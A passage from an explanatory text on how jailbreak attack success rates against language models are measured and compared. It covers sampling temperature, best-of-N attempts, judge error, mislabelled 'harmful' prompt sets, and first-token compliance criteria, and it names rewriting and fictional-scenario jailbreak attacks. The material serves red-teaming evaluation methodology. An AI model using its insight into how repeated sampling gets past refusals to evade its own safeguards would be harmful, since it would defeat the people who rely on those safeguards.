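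Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies from each decoding setting. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success probability for many prompts and raised it slightly above zero for others, so the average barely changed. As with attacks A and B, the average and the rate over many attempts depend on different features of how success probabilities are distributed across prompts.

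Nguyen and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the number of replies each attack could generate. On the Vicuna model, an attack that rewrites requests led their fictional-scenario attack by 32 points when the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 replies per request and the fictional-scenario attack could generate one. When both could generate up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

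A comparison of attack rates can be invalid even when two studies use the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates can still be 60% for one system and 46% for the other if the judge's mistakes are mostly false positives on the first and mostly missed successes on the second.

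The test prompts can also be invalid. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes ten about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high compliance mass on an acceptable prompt is not evidence that an attack bypassed refusal.

### Two papers with different rules

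Under the first-token criterion, an attack success rate estimates the chance that, for a prompt from the population, the probability of a compliant first token reaches the cutoff under the stated conditions. That chance depends on which first tokens count as compliant, the cutoff and the number of attempts. If two papers differ on any of these, their attack success rates estimate different probabilities.

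Some comparisons are still possible, because adding tokens to the compliant set, lowering the cutoff, or counting the best of more attempts can never lower an attack's success rate. If the paper that is stricter on all three reports the higher rate, its attack has the higher rate under either paper's rules.

Suppose two invented papers test different attacks on the same model and prompts, using the same template.

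| | Paper X | Paper Y |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant set | "Sure", "Here", "Certainly" | Everything outside the refusal set |
| Cutoff | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Attempts per prompt | 1 | Best of 10 |
| Reported rate | 55% | 48% |

X's attack would score at least 55% under Y's looser rule, and Y's attack would score at most 48% under X's stricter rule, so apart from sampling error, X's attack leads under either rule. If Y had reported 70%, the looser rule could explain the whole difference, and the comparison would not show which attack is stronger. The argument also fails if each paper is stricter in some respect, for example if X used the higher cutoff but allowed more attempts.

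Published first-token measures often can't be ordered in this way. An attack can succeed under Arditi and colleagues' refusal mass but fail under Li and colleagues' logit gap, or the reverse, and Kumar and Ahuja's measure uses no token list at all. To compare results from these studies, a researcher would have to compute the same measure on all the attacks.

That is much easier if the original researchers kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their reanalysis because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough. For a first-token measure, researchers would only need to save the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens for every prompt and attempt, along with the template and decoding settings. Others could then apply their own token list and cutoff, and the total probability of the unsaved tokens would limit the error in the result.

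If the aim is to compare real compliance, using the same rule for both attacks satisfies only the first of the two conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target system and attack. The equivalent for the first-token criterion is to report $a$, the rate of real success after compliant openings, and $b$, the rate after other openings.
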